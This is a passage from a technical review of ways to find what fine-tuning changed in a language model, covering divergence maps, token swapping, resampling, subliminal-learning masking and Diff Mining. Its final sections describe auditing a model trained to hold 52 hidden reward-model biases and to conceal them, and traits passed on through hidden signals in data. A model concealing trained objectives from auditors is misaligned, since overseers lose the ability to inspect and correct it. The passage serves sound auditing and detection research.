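The two models' top-k token sets also overlap, by more than 80% on average for SimpleRL when k is at least 2 and by slightly less for DAPO. *Sparse but Critical* concludes that RLVR selects among plausible candidates and seldom promotes a token to which the base model gave very low probability.

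The training method makes this result likely, because GRPO can reward only tokens that the model produces. Even if all 16 answers share the same text up to some position, a token with a probability of 0.1% there has a 1.6% chance of appearing next in at least one of them. For a token with a probability of 20%, the chance is 97%.

Training recipes also limit how fast a token's probability can rise. In a standard setting, a training step stops rewarding an increase once the probability reaches 1.2 times its value at the start of the step. DAPO raises this limit to 1.28 and drops the penalty that GRPO usually applies for drifting from a reference model. Both limits slow large increases but still allow them over many steps. A token that rose exactly to the limit at each step would take about 22 steps to go from 1% to 50% with the lower limit and 16 with the higher one.

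SimpleRL and DAPO differ in more than this limit on each step, so the researchers also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data with the DAPO recipe, one with each limit. The higher limit produced more divergent positions, changed more confident predictions and promoted more tokens that had been very unlikely. The lower limit produced fewer divergent positions, but the most extreme scores and the average score at the start of the answer were higher. It also left the model with much lower entropy at divergent positions.

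An answer can be very unlikely under the base model even if each of its tokens is plausible. Suppose an answer has 300 positions where the trained model gives the chosen token 60% probability and the base model gives it 30%, and the two models agree elsewhere. The base model is then 2^300 (about 10^90) times less likely than the trained model to write that exact answer. It might still reach the correct result by another route, since a solution does not need all 300 of those choices.

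The ranks also depend on the trained model's earlier words. Once an answer contains "Let me check this by", the base model can continue with a sensible check even if it would seldom have started one, so the whole check counts as one reordered token. Even though RLVR rarely introduces new tokens, it may therefore often introduce new behavior. Swapping tokens between the two models, covered in the next section, is a better test of what the base model can do.

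### How the divergent set forms during training

To follow the change over time, *Sparse but Critical* saved intermediate versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B during DAPO training and scored them all on the same answers, which the final version (checkpoint 200) had generated.

Divergence from the base model increased throughout training. The 95th and 99th percentiles rose faster than the lower ones, which the researchers interpret as a sign that change becomes concentrated in a few positions. A widening gap alone is weak evidence for this. If every score doubled, a low score would go from 0.001 to 0.002 and a high one from 0.2 to 0.4. The gap would double, but the scores would be no more concentrated. For concentration to increase, the ratio between the high and low percentiles would have to grow.

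The study also compared the set of divergent positions at each checkpoint with the final set, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. For example, if an early checkpoint has 60 divergent positions, the final one has 100 and they share 50, the overlap is 50/110, or 0.45. The overlap rose gradually for most of the run and then sharply near the end.

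The researchers describe the shifts as increasingly focused and stable, but part of the late rise in overlap comes from comparing each checkpoint with the last one. The last checkpoint's overlap with itself is 1, and the checkpoints just before it are similar models. A fixed threshold adds to the effect, because a position whose score grows slowly from 0.02 to 0.11 joins the set of divergent positions only when it passes 0.1, possibly in the last few steps. Comparing each checkpoint with the one before it would show whether the set had settled.

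Measuring divergence on the final model's answers can also hide temporary changes. If the model briefly learned to open with a certain phrase and later dropped it, the final answers would not contain the text that followed that phrase. Answers saved from several stages of training would cover more of these cases.

Divergence stayed sparse with longer training in the only relevant comparison. Qwen3-8B was trained for nearly twice as many steps as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and still showed little divergence at most positions. Because the two are different base models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra steps.

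### How supervised training differs

*Sparse but Critical* also trained Qwen2.5-32B with SFT on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, for five passes through the data. On AIME 2024, the SFT model had more divergent positions than the DAPO model, and its divergence scores stayed elevated throughout the answer, with a further peak at the start. At divergent positions, its top candidate tokens overlapped less with the base model's, and it more often promoted tokens to which the base model had given low probability.

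*SRFT* (2025), which proposes combining supervised and reinforcement training in a single stage, reports similar results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the same prompts, SFT changed token probabilities across the entire response, while reinforcement learning changed a small subset of them and left numbers and mathematical statements mostly unchanged.

A third comparison also tests models outside mathematics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems using either SFT or reinforcement learning. For SFT, they used solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct final answers. They trained one SFT model on solutions from the larger model's "thinking" mode and another on solutions from its "no-think" mode. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct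 answers.

| | Base | SFT, no-think | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on four mathematics tests | 27.7% | 32.3% | 53.8% |
| Accuracy on IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| KL from base, mathematics problems | | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| KL from base, IFEval | | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| Average rank shift | | 10.6 | 0.98 |

On IFEval, whose prompts contain requirements such as a title in double angle brackets, the SFT model changed about 15 times as much as the reinforcement learning model, measured by KL. The SFT model also lost much of its ability to follow instructions, so the extra divergence was probably not just harmless rewording.

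Huan and colleagues also list the shifted tokens in the models' answers to two prompts. On a puzzle about the weights of imaginary creatures, 15 tokens shifted in the reinforcement learning model's answer and 390 in an SFT model's. On a request for a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158. The SFT model's shifted words included "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", even for the email. Huan and colleagues call many of these words irrelevant to the task.

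The counts need to be read alongside the answer lengths, since a model that thinks aloud before writing an email produces far more tokens that can shift. The shifted words are typical of a reasoning model's written thoughts, which the SFT training data contained. As with the medical and mathematical training described earlier, the divergent positions reflect the content of the data, but here the model also applied a habit from mathematics where it did not belong.

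### Is the difference due to the training method?

The SFT and reinforcement learning models in these studies differ in several ways, starting with the source of the training text. In all the SFT runs above whose data are known, another model wrote the solutions. If the base model gives a token a probability of 1%, each occurrence in the SFT data raises the token's logit with a gradient of magnitude 0.99, and SFT has no wrong answers that would lower it. A GRPO run would seldom sample that token. Training the base model by SFT on its own correct answers would separate the effect of imitation from that of another model's style.

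The two runs also differed in learning rate, which scales each change to the weights. Huan and colleagues trained both for about 140 steps, but the learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT (5 × 10⁻⁵) than for reinforcement learning (10⁻⁶). This could explain part of the gap in KL.

*Sparse but Critical* measured how far the weights moved by dividing the sum of their absolute changes by the sum of their absolute values before and after training. Both methods used the same amount of data and the same number of steps.

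| Model | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00143 | 0.00347 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.00136 | 0.00944 |

The study cites these figures as evidence that reinforcement learning makes sparse, targeted adjustments. The totals show that the adjustments were smaller, but not that they were sparse, because a tiny change to every weight and a large change to a few can give the same sum. The figures are equally consistent with SFT having been the stronger treatment.

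Weak training alone can't explain why the reinforcement learning model diverged less, however, because its accuracy also improved more. In the Qwen3-14B experiment, it gained 26 percentage points in mathematics with a KL of 0.084, while the no-think SFT model gained under 5 points with a KL of 0.372. SFT might have matched that gain with less divergence at a smaller learning rate, but only runs at several learning rates could settle the question.

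SFT models also differ greatly from one another. Huan and colleagues measured shifts in the internal states of released models by projecting the states onto their two main directions and comparing the averages before and after training. On mathematics problems, the shift was 2.4 for S1.1-32B and 410 for OpenThinker3-7B, both SFT models, and 2.6 for a Qwen model trained with DAPO. On tasks that need little reasoning, S1.1-32B shifted by 7.5 and the DAPO model by 1.1. However, S1.1-32B was trained from an instruction-tuned model, and the DAPO model from a base model.

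Whether SFT helps or harms can depend on the training data. *The Imitation Game* trained Qwen3-4B separately on competitive programming tasks and on everyday word problems that its pipeline built from those tasks.

| Training data | Average general reasoning score after SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday word problems | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| Original programming tasks | 45.1 | 56.5 |

Both methods raised the score above the untrained 58.9 with the first set and lowered it with the second, but SFT lowered it much more. These are benchmark scores, not divergences, but they suggest that we can learn little about SFT in general from a map of one SFT model. SFT also used about 114,000 training examples, while GRPO used 10,000 prompts.

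Finally, *Sparse but Critical* scored each trained model on its own answers, and Huan and colleagues computed rank shifts the same way. In both studies, part of the gap may therefore come from differences in the text being scored.

The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that, with common training recipes, RLVR on mathematics changes fewer predictions than SFT on another model's solutions. Nearly all the reinforcement learning models studied are Qwen models, with one Mistral model, and almost all of the training and most of the tests involve mathematics. Reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, where a model must choose actions as well as words, could produce a different map.

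## Testing whether a divergent position changes the outcome

A high score shows that two models predict a position differently, but not that the difference affects the answer. A position where the trained model writes "So" instead of the base model's "Thus" can score as high as one where the trained model begins a check that catches an arithmetic error, because the score measures only the prediction at that position and not its effect on the text that follows.

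The easiest evidence to get comes from answers already scored and graded. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B-Base answer mathematics problems, scored each token against Qwen3-8B, a much larger reasoning model, and averaged the 100 highest scores in each answer. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher average than a randomly chosen right one 85% of the time on GSM8K and 77% of the time on MATH500, a harder set. The base model's entropy, which can be computed without a second model, separated wrong answers from right ones nearly as well, at 82% and 72%.

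The two results are close partly because of the score. Shen and colleagues used cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence from the base model to the reasoning model plus the base model's entropy, so a position where the base model is uncertain scores high even if the two models agree. A hard problem can also cause both the disagreement and the wrong answer. To show that a position affects the answer, a researcher has to change the token there and see whether the answer changes.

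### Swapping tokens while a model writes

The cross-sampling procedure in *Sparse but Critical* has five steps.

1. Choose the model that writes by default (the primary model), the model that steps in (the intervention model), a divergence threshold and a maximum number of swaps.
2. At each step, give both models the text so far and compute the JS between their next-token distributions.
3. If the JS exceeds the threshold and some of the budget remains, sample the next token from the intervention model. Otherwise, sample it from the primary model.
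4. Add the token to the text and continue until the answer ends.
5. Grade the answer, then repeat with many answers and several budgets.

In the forward direction, the base model generates the text and the trained model intervenes, which tests whether a few of the trained model's token choices are enough to produce its accuracy. In the reverse direction, the models swap roles, which tests whether the trained model's accuracy depends on those choices. Once the intervention budget runs out, the primary model generates the rest alone.

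The table gives the results for the two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Some swaps change nothing because the intervention model samples the token the primary model would have used, so the table has a separate count of swaps that changed the token. The counts are averages per answer.

| Test | Trained model | Model that writes | Swaps that changed the token | All swaps | Writer's accuracy alone | Accuracy with swaps |
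|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.86%) | 75 | 8.23% | Over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5%) | 51 | 25.52% | Below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 410 | 8.23% | Over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 258 | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.53%) | 26 | 5.3% | Over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained | 31 (4.73%) | 53 | 12.71% | Below 4% |
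| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 230 (6.47%) | 326 | 4.8% | Over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained | 181 (9.89%) | 261 | 32% | Below 4.5% |

In every row, swapping a small share of the tokens moved the writer's accuracy to about the other model's level. The same happened with Mistral-Small-24B and its SimpleRL version. The percentages make the DAPO changes look smaller than they are, since 280 changed tokens in one answer is a lot of help.

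On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 changed tokens scored over 14%, while SimpleRL alone scored 12.71%. *Sparse but Critical* suggests that the mixture may avoid some of the trained model's mistakes. The gap could also be due to chance. It is about 12 answers out of 960 (32 for each of 30 problems), and the base model's own accuracy on this test was 5.3% in one experiment and 4.8% in another.

### What the recovery proves

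Part of the result follows from the method. With an unlimited budget, the mixture uses the trained model's predictions wherever the two models differ by more than the threshold, and very similar predictions everywhere else. As the threshold approaches zero, the mixture becomes the trained model, so their accuracies have to match. The same argument applies in the reverse direction.

The mixture reached the trained model's accuracy without the small differences below the threshold, so on these tests they contributed little to accuracy, even when added up over a long answer.

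Not every swapped position necessarily matters. Perhaps 30 of DAPO's 280 changed tokens produce the entire gain and the other 250 only vary the wording. The swap budget was meant to help test this. Accuracy rose steadily as the budget grew, and the first few swaps already helped. *Sparse but Critical* concludes that the gains are spread over many decision points.

However, a smooth average can hide sudden changes in individual answers. Suppose each of 100 answers turns from wrong to right at a single swap, which is equally likely to be any of the first 40. Average accuracy would then rise in a straight line, although only one swap mattered in each answer. To tell whether an answer changes gradually or suddenly, a researcher can sample several endings after each swap and plot the success rate for that answer alone.

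The budget also confounds the number of swaps with their position in the text, because a budget of 10 always covers the first 10 divergent positions. Applying the same budget starting from the middle of the answer would show whether early swaps are especially valuable.

Most of the base model's tokens in the reverse experiment were sensible alternatives, but they still made the solutions go wrong. *Sparse but Critical* takes this as evidence that the reasoning is sensitive to choices a human reader would consider interchangeable. That seems right for the swaps as a group, but the experiment can't show which of the harmless-looking tokens caused the errors.

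### Controls for cross-sampling

In the appendix to *Sparse but Critical*, replacing tokens at random positions improved accuracy much more slowly than replacing the same number at divergent positions. This control tests whether a better model's tokens might raise accuracy wherever they are inserted, but it covers only DAPO on AIME 2024.

The random-swap control is weaker than it looks because its count includes swaps that leave the token unchanged. Swaps at divergent positions made up 11.9% of the tokens in the main experiment. If random swaps hit such positions at the same rate, only about 49 of 410 land on one. At most of the others, the models make nearly the same prediction, so swapping can have little effect. The control confirms that the trained model's tokens don't help where the models already agree, which was almost certain beforehand.

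A harder test is to swap at the positions where the base model is most uncertain, regardless of divergence. If that works equally well, the map adds little beyond the base model's entropy. *Sparse but Critical* doesn't include this control, but Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran a version of it in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, comparing four pairs of base and RLVR-trained Qwen models on MATH-500 with greedy decoding.

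They tried three ways of choosing the token while the base model wrote:

- Wherever the two models' first choices differed, they inserted the trained model's choice. This changed 1% to 4% of the tokens and reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly.
- At the same kind of position, they inserted a random alternative from the base model's top 20. Accuracy was no better than the base model's, and often worse.
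- Wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, they inserted the trained model's choice, whether or not the models disagreed. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of the tokens. It matched the trained model exactly on one pair, came close on another and clearly improved on the base model in the other two.

The first experiment shows how few tokens the mixture had to change to reproduce the trained model's answers. The exact match is not evidence that those tokens caused the gain, because under greedy decoding, a mixture that takes the trained model's first choice wherever it differs from the base model's always produces the same answer as the trained model.

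The random alternatives show that the particular token matters, not just the disturbance to the base model at these positions. But a random token from the top 20 may be a poor continuation, so a fairer control would insert the base model's second most likely token.

The entropy experiment is the most useful of the three because its result wasn't guaranteed. It suggests that, for this kind of training, most of the important positions are ones where the base model is uncertain. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a position important, since a swap has no systematic effect where both models make the same prediction. An entropy rule works because it covers the divergent positions, along with some where the models agree. It would miss the confident predictions that DAPO overrides, described earlier, so I expect a divergence map to have a larger advantage over an entropy rule on a DAPO model.

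Researchers studying fine-tuning should swap tokens only between a model and its own base. Shen and colleagues swapped tokens between models of different sizes, and found that a 0.6-billion-parameter base model recovered most of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's ability when the larger model supplied about 8% of the tokens. With this help, the base model even outperformed the post-trained model of its own size. The result is useful for reasoning with less compute, but it can't show what training changed, because the two models differ in size as well as training.

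### What cross-sampling costs

Both models have to be in memory together and run at every step, so writing one answer takes about as much compute as writing it once with each model. Most of the compute goes into the budget curve. To measure accuracy at each budget, *Sparse but Critical* lets the primary model finish the answer and grades it, then goes back to where that ending began and continues with the swaps.

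Suppose 960 answers have 1,000 tokens and 75 swaps each. Finishing every answer after every swap takes 72,000 completions. If these average 500 tokens, that is 36 million generated tokens, compared with about 1 million in the answers themselves. Finishing each answer at only five swap counts, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75, reduces the total to about 2.4 million tokens and still shows the shape of the curve.

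The test also needs an outcome that a program or a judge can grade reliably, such as the final answer to a math problem. For a model that may have learned to promote a brand, the outcome could be the share of answers that name the brand. Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the accuracy, or report results for several thresholds, because a threshold chosen afterward can make the number of swaps look smaller than it would be on new problems.

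### Resampling from one position

Cross-sampling tests a group of positions. To test a single position, a researcher can cut the text off just before it and let the models continue from there. Kempf and colleagues did this with two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable version and a later preview.

They had one release answer the prompts and scored every position with the entropy-adjusted KL described earlier. They call the tokens at the highest-scoring positions across all the answers fork tokens. For each one, they gave both releases the prompt and the answer up to that point, and sampled 20 short completions from each at a temperature of 1, which leaves the models' probabilities unchanged. A language model then read the completions and proposed hypotheses about how the two releases differed.

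The search found real disagreements. In an answer to a least-squares problem, all 20 of the preview's completions opened the formula with a double dollar sign, which puts it on its own line, while all 20 of the stable version's opened it with a single one. In an answer with suggestions for an anniversary message, the preview always used headings and the stable version always used bold text. In a third answer, about a computer mouse that kept disconnecting, 18 of the stable version's 20 completions had nearly the same heading, while the preview's headings varied.

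Most of the differences were of this kind, and Kempf and colleagues suggest that token-level methods "may inherently struggle to produce abstract hypotheses". They mean claims about behavior, such as that a model gives reckless advice, rather than claims about punctuation.

This is partly right, since an attitude or a line of argument belongs to a whole answer and no single token contains it. But the experiment is a weak test of the general claim, because much of the change was in formatting and there may have been few deeper differences to find. When Kempf and colleagues checked by hand, they found tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's, and LaTeX equations in 11.1% and 5.2%, respectively. Their methods for comparing finished answers also found mainly formatting differences between the two models, along with a more narrative, conversational style in the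 stable version.

The Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, described earlier, would be a better test. Both methods that compared finished answers showed that it gave harmful advice, so finding only formatting in a search of its fork tokens would strongly support the authors' reading.

Several changes to the procedure might also help.

The entropy-adjusted score favors positions where each model is nearly certain of a different token, and formatting habits produce such positions. Suppose one model gives 99% to a double dollar sign and 1% to a single one, and the other model does the reverse. The KL is 4.5 and the score is 40. At a choice between two words where one model splits 70/30 and the other 30/70, the KL is 0.34 and the score is 0.28. The formatting position therefore ranks above the word choice, with a value 13 times higher under plain KL and 145 times higher under the adjusted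 score. Ranking only the content positions, with the grouping described earlier, would remove much of this problem.

A single habit can fill the top of the list of divergent positions, because a model that prefers double dollar signs prefers them at every formula. Grouping the positions by the pair of tokens the two models prefer, then reading one or two from each group, makes the rarer differences easier to find.

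To show whether two models recommend different things, the completions have to be long enough to include the recommendation. A completion of a dozen words may include a heading but end before the advice below it.

**Other prompts.** Few ordinary requests bring out a narrow trait, as the experiment with the Gemma model showed. A better ranking can't reveal a difference that isn't in the text.

The descriptions of fork tokens could be grouped into themes, as Kempf and colleagues' language-model method does for finished answers. That method gave the more abstract results. Ten forks that each show a slightly bolder recommendation might together suggest a hypothesis that no single fork would.

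The number of samples limits what resampling can find. A behavior that appears in 5% of completions has a 36% chance of being absent from a sample of 20. The judge also needs a control, because a language model asked for differences will usually report some even when there are none. Giving it two sets of completions from the same model shows how many hypotheses it produces in that case.

### Separating the token from the model

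In the Gemini experiment, each release wrote its own completions, so both the token at the fork and the model that continued from it changed. This is enough to describe how the models differ, but it can't show that the token caused the difference, because the preview might have used headings whichever token was at the fork.

To isolate the token's effect, the researcher forces each model's preferred token in turn and lets the same model continue from both. Doing this with both models gives four combinations. The invented figures below are the percentages of continuations that end in a correct answer.

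| | Base model continues | Trained model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's token | 20% | 45% |
| Trained model's token | 50% | 55% |

Here the choice of token makes a difference of 30 points when the base model continues and 10 points when the trained model does. The trained model can often recover from the worse token, but the base model usually can't. If the two rows had been the same, the position would have been divergent but unimportant for this answer.

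Detecting a rise from 20% to 50% with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 36 continuations for each of the two tokens compared. Detecting a rise from 25% to 35% takes about 325. If each continuation is 500 tokens long, the smaller test requires generating 36,000 tokens for one position and one model, and the larger one 325,000. Testing is practical for the top few positions on a map, but not for every divergent position in a thousand answers.

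### Masking divergent tokens during training

Research on subliminal learning tests divergent positions differently, by removing them from a model's training. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write datasets containing only number sequences. A "student" model trained on these datasets acquired the trait, even though the numbers never mention owls. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the trait transfers only if the teacher and student share a base model.

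Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied which tokens carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* summarizes their finding as follows: the transfer depends on rare "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Suppose an owl-loving teacher writes "231, 608, 497". If a cat-loving teacher would predict the same first two numbers but then 512, the 497 is a divergence token.

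Masking such a token means leaving it out of the student's training loss,

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 at the masked tokens and 1 elsewhere. The student still reads 497 as part of the sequence, but training no longer pushes it to predict 497 there. Masking the divergence tokens removed most of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) adds that, in the same study, training on the divergence tokens alone preserved it.

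*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports a similar result for a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference transferred in seven of eight models, with shifts of under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its size, and the remainder was within the noise.

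*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* offers a reason why so few tokens matter. It measured how much more probable each token was under prompts that asked for a trait than under neutral ones. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total absolute difference in sequences written with a preference for owls, and 71% in sequences written with a prompt for malicious responses. This is more striking the longer the sequences are, since five tokens make up 25% of a 20-token sequence but only 2% of a 250-token one.

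This setting differs from comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version in three ways. Divergence tokens mark disagreement between teachers with different traits, not between a model before and after training. The intervention changes what a student learns, whereas cross-sampling changes what a finished model writes. The outcome is a preference that shows up later, on unrelated prompts, so a divergence token can have a large effect on training while making no difference to the number sequence that contains it.

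Choosing the tokens by divergence rather than meaning is important. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) raised a teacher's probability for one word, such as an animal's name, and then excluded that word from the student's training loss. The student's probability for the word still rose, because the teacher's training had also shifted the probabilities of other tokens. Filtering the data for that word would therefore not have stopped the transfer.

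Akgül and colleagues did roughly the reverse of masking. They applied their main training loss only at positions where the base model is uncertain, and kept predictions elsewhere close to the base model's. They report that this method matches or exceeds full reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks, using a few hundred of the base model's own answers. This supports the view that training at a small set of positions can be enough, although the method selects those positions by entropy rather than divergence.

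Developers could apply masking to an ordinary fine-tune if they still have the training data. They would score the tokens in that data, mask the highest-scoring ones, train again and check whether the unwanted behavior remains. A second run that masks the same number of randomly chosen tokens would show whether the behavior disappeared because of which tokens were masked or only because the model had fewer tokens to learn from. Each condition requires a full training run. An outside auditor usually has neither the data nor the training setup, and so is limited to swapping and resampling.

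## Summarising logit differences over a whole corpus

Reading positions one by one takes too long for a whole corpus. A map of 1,000 web documents with 30 tokens each has 30,000 positions, and at ten seconds per position a reader would need about 83 hours. The reader might also miss the effect of fine-tuning, which can raise the logits of a topic's words a little at every position without making any one position dark.

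The alternative is to find the vocabulary tokens whose logits the fine-tuned model repeatedly raises, whatever the text is about. A model trained on documents about baking may raise the logit of "cake" after "The train was", although it would almost never write the word there.

### Counting the most raised tokens

Diff Mining, which Kocher and colleagues published in August 2026, does this in five steps.

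1. Take *N* texts from a general corpus and keep the first *T* tokens of each.
2. Run both models on the texts and compute the logit difference of every vocabulary token at every position.
3. At each position, list the *K* tokens with the largest differences.
4. For each token, count the positions where it made the list.
5. Output the *K* tokens with the highest counts.

In symbols, the count for token $v$ is

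$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[v \in S^{(n,t)}\big],$$

where $S^{(n,t)}$ is the list from step 3 at position $t$ of text $n$. The suggested *K* is 100, with the defaults of *N* = 1,000 and *T* = 30 mentioned earlier.

The invented example below has three positions, a vocabulary of five tokens and *K* = 2. The numbers are logit differences.

| Token | After "The train was" | After "My bank offers" | After "She painted the" | Count |
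|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cake" | **1.2** | **0.9** | **3.1** | 3 |
| "oven" | 0.4 | **1.1** | **2.8** | 2 |
| "late" | **1.5** | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| "loan" | −0.3 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| "red" | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.5 | 0 |

The two largest differences in each column are in bold. "Late" has the largest difference in the first column but isn't bold in any other, so the output is "cake" and "oven". Every difference in the third column is high, probably because logits can include an arbitrary constant, which shifts the whole column equally and so doesn't affect the counts.

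Kocher and colleagues also tried counting the positions where a token's difference is above zero, and the constant does affect this count. In the example, "late" would tie with "cake" at three positions. If the constant in the third column is 2, removing it would reduce the count for "late" to two.

A positive logit difference alone is weak evidence that fine-tuning favoured a token. In a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, but the logit of "Applied", which has little to do with baking, also rose at 20,179. The average rise was 2.94 for "cake" and 0.67 for "Applied". Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, and subtracting one rise from the other removes any such constant. The remaining difference of 2.27 means that fine-tuning multiplied the odds of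 "cake" relative to "Applied" by a geometric mean of about ten.

Kocher and colleagues varied each setting on a similar model and got good results with *K* at 100 or more, at least about 10 positions per text, and at least a few hundred texts. Ranking tokens by their mean or median difference gave noisy results or none.

### Why rare tokens are informative

A large rise in a rare token's logit adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. If "cake" has a probability of one in a million after "The train was", raising its logit by 2.94 adds 0.00004 to the KL, a hundredth of the median KL for the closest compressed copy of Qwen3.6. A KL map therefore can't show this change at any single position. Counting over 30,000 positions can reveal it because the rise recurs and most of the noise doesn't.

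Summarising logit differences over a corpus can reveal things that the fine-tuned model doesn't write. One test model had learned to prefer cats from number sequences alone, through subliminal learning. On ordinary web text, its most frequently raised token was "cats", listed at 11.7% of positions, and "kitten", "animal" and "kitty" were among the first six. Another model had learned to play a guessing game without revealing the secret word, "smile". Its list included "selfies", "emojis" and "photos".

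The list can also miss a large change in probability. Suppose fine-tuning raises "No" from 60% to 90% as the answer to a medical question. Its logit rises by about 1.8 relative to the other tokens, and in a vocabulary of 150,000, just 100 rare tokens with larger rises would keep "No" off the list. Even if "No" made the list at that position, one appearance would hardly change its count over the corpus. A KL map would show the change clearly.

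Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* amplifies the same logit differences and samples from the result, so that rare behaviors appear more often.

### Separating several topics

A single list mixes everything the model has learned. Kocher and colleagues' second method splits the list using non-negative matrix factorization, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents.

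The input is the matrix described earlier, here called $M$, in which each position's row keeps only its 100 largest positive logit differences. With the default settings and a vocabulary of 150,000, that is 4.5 billion cells, of which at most 3 million are not zero. The analyst chooses the number of topics, and the software looks for two much smaller tables without negative numbers, such that

$$M \approx WH.$$

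Each row of $H$ is a topic, with a weight for every token. Each row of $W$ gives the strength of each topic at one position. Tokens whose logits tend to rise at the same positions end up in the same topic. The analyst reads the highest-weighted tokens in each topic.

The test model had learned two sets of false facts. One was about baking, such as that professionals bake cakes at 450°F with butter straight from the freezer. The other was that programmers widely use the comment "ignore below" to make reviewers skip messy code. With five topics, the method produced these groups:

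| Topic | Examples of its highest-weighted tokens | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cake", "culinary", "Bakery", Chinese words for baking and cooking | Baking |
| 2 | "Script", "Code", "Source", "Track", "guard" | Programming |
| 3 | "ATERIAL", "ENTION", "PLICATION" | Parts of words in capitals |
| 4 | "oration", "encing", "ulação" | Lowercase word endings |
| 5 | Miscellaneous words | The same leading space and capitalization |

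The first two topics match the two subjects. The odd-looking "Guard" and "Track" fit the training documents, which describe fictitious products with names such as "CodeGuard" and many of which contain tracking numbers. Kocher and colleagues trace the capitals in topic 3 to the documents' headings.

Topics 4 and 5 probably reflect the reference text more than the training. Word endings can only follow an incomplete word, so they rise together at those positions. The topics also overlap, since "Cake" is among the ten highest-weighted tokens of topics 2, 3 and 4 as well. A setting that penalizes tokens for belonging to several topics can reduce this overlap. An auditor without the training data would see five groups and have to work out that only two are subjects.

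No topic contains the false claims themselves. "Code" and "Script" suggest programming, but the auditor would still have to question the model to learn about "ignore below".

### Tests on diluted fine-tuning

The main evaluation compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The lens turns the average difference between two models' activations into a list of tokens.

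Kocher and colleagues used versions of the baking model trained on the false documents mixed with varying amounts of ordinary pre-training text, from none to twice the amount of false documents. The forum post *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces*, by Minder and colleagues, explains why mixing makes detection harder. A model trained only on texts about cakes can reduce its errors by favoring cake words everywhere, but such a strong bias no longer helps if unrelated texts are present from the start.

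Two scores, relevance and usefulness, measured success. For relevance, GPT-5 mini used a description of the fine-tuning to classify each token in the list as relevant or not. For usefulness, an agent built on GPT-5 received the token list and could question both models, much as in the toolkit's test described earlier. GPT-5 mini then graded the agent's hypothesis about the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. A 2 meant the agent had found the rough topic, and a 5 required more than 75% of the key facts in general terms and at least 25% of them exactly.

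Diff Mining scored higher than the Activation Difference Lens on both measures at every mixture. But in many cases, adding ordinary text also raised pornographic tokens. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the base model's earlier training had suppressed these words and that further training on web text brought them back. An auditor could easily mistake these tokens for evidence of what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

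### The 52 hidden biases

The harder test was the Llama 3.3 70B model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, which was also trained to hide them. One pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of those beliefs. For three corpora, the table gives the percentage of positions where a token was among the 100 whose logits rose most, using the token's highest-scoring spelling. A dash means the token isn't in the published list, which stops at between 5% and 7%.

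| Token | Web text | Multilingual text | GSM8K problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% | 16.7% | 48.1% |
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | – | 6.3% |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| "color" | – | 16.8% | – |
| "odds" | – | – | 14.5% |

On multilingual text, "color" had the highest count, and words such as "verde" and "violet" also appeared on the list. But "Kotlin" dropped off, so switching to multilingual text also lost some information. An auditor who runs several corpora should therefore compare the lists instead of replacing one with another.

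The figure of one third should be treated with some caution, because Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to beliefs they already knew. They matched "Kotlin", a programming language, to the belief that reward models penalize a certain kind of data type in Kotlin code. They matched "Math" to the belief that reward models give higher scores to answers that reassure users that mathematics is difficult. Few auditors would guess either belief from the token, but they would know which topic to investigate.

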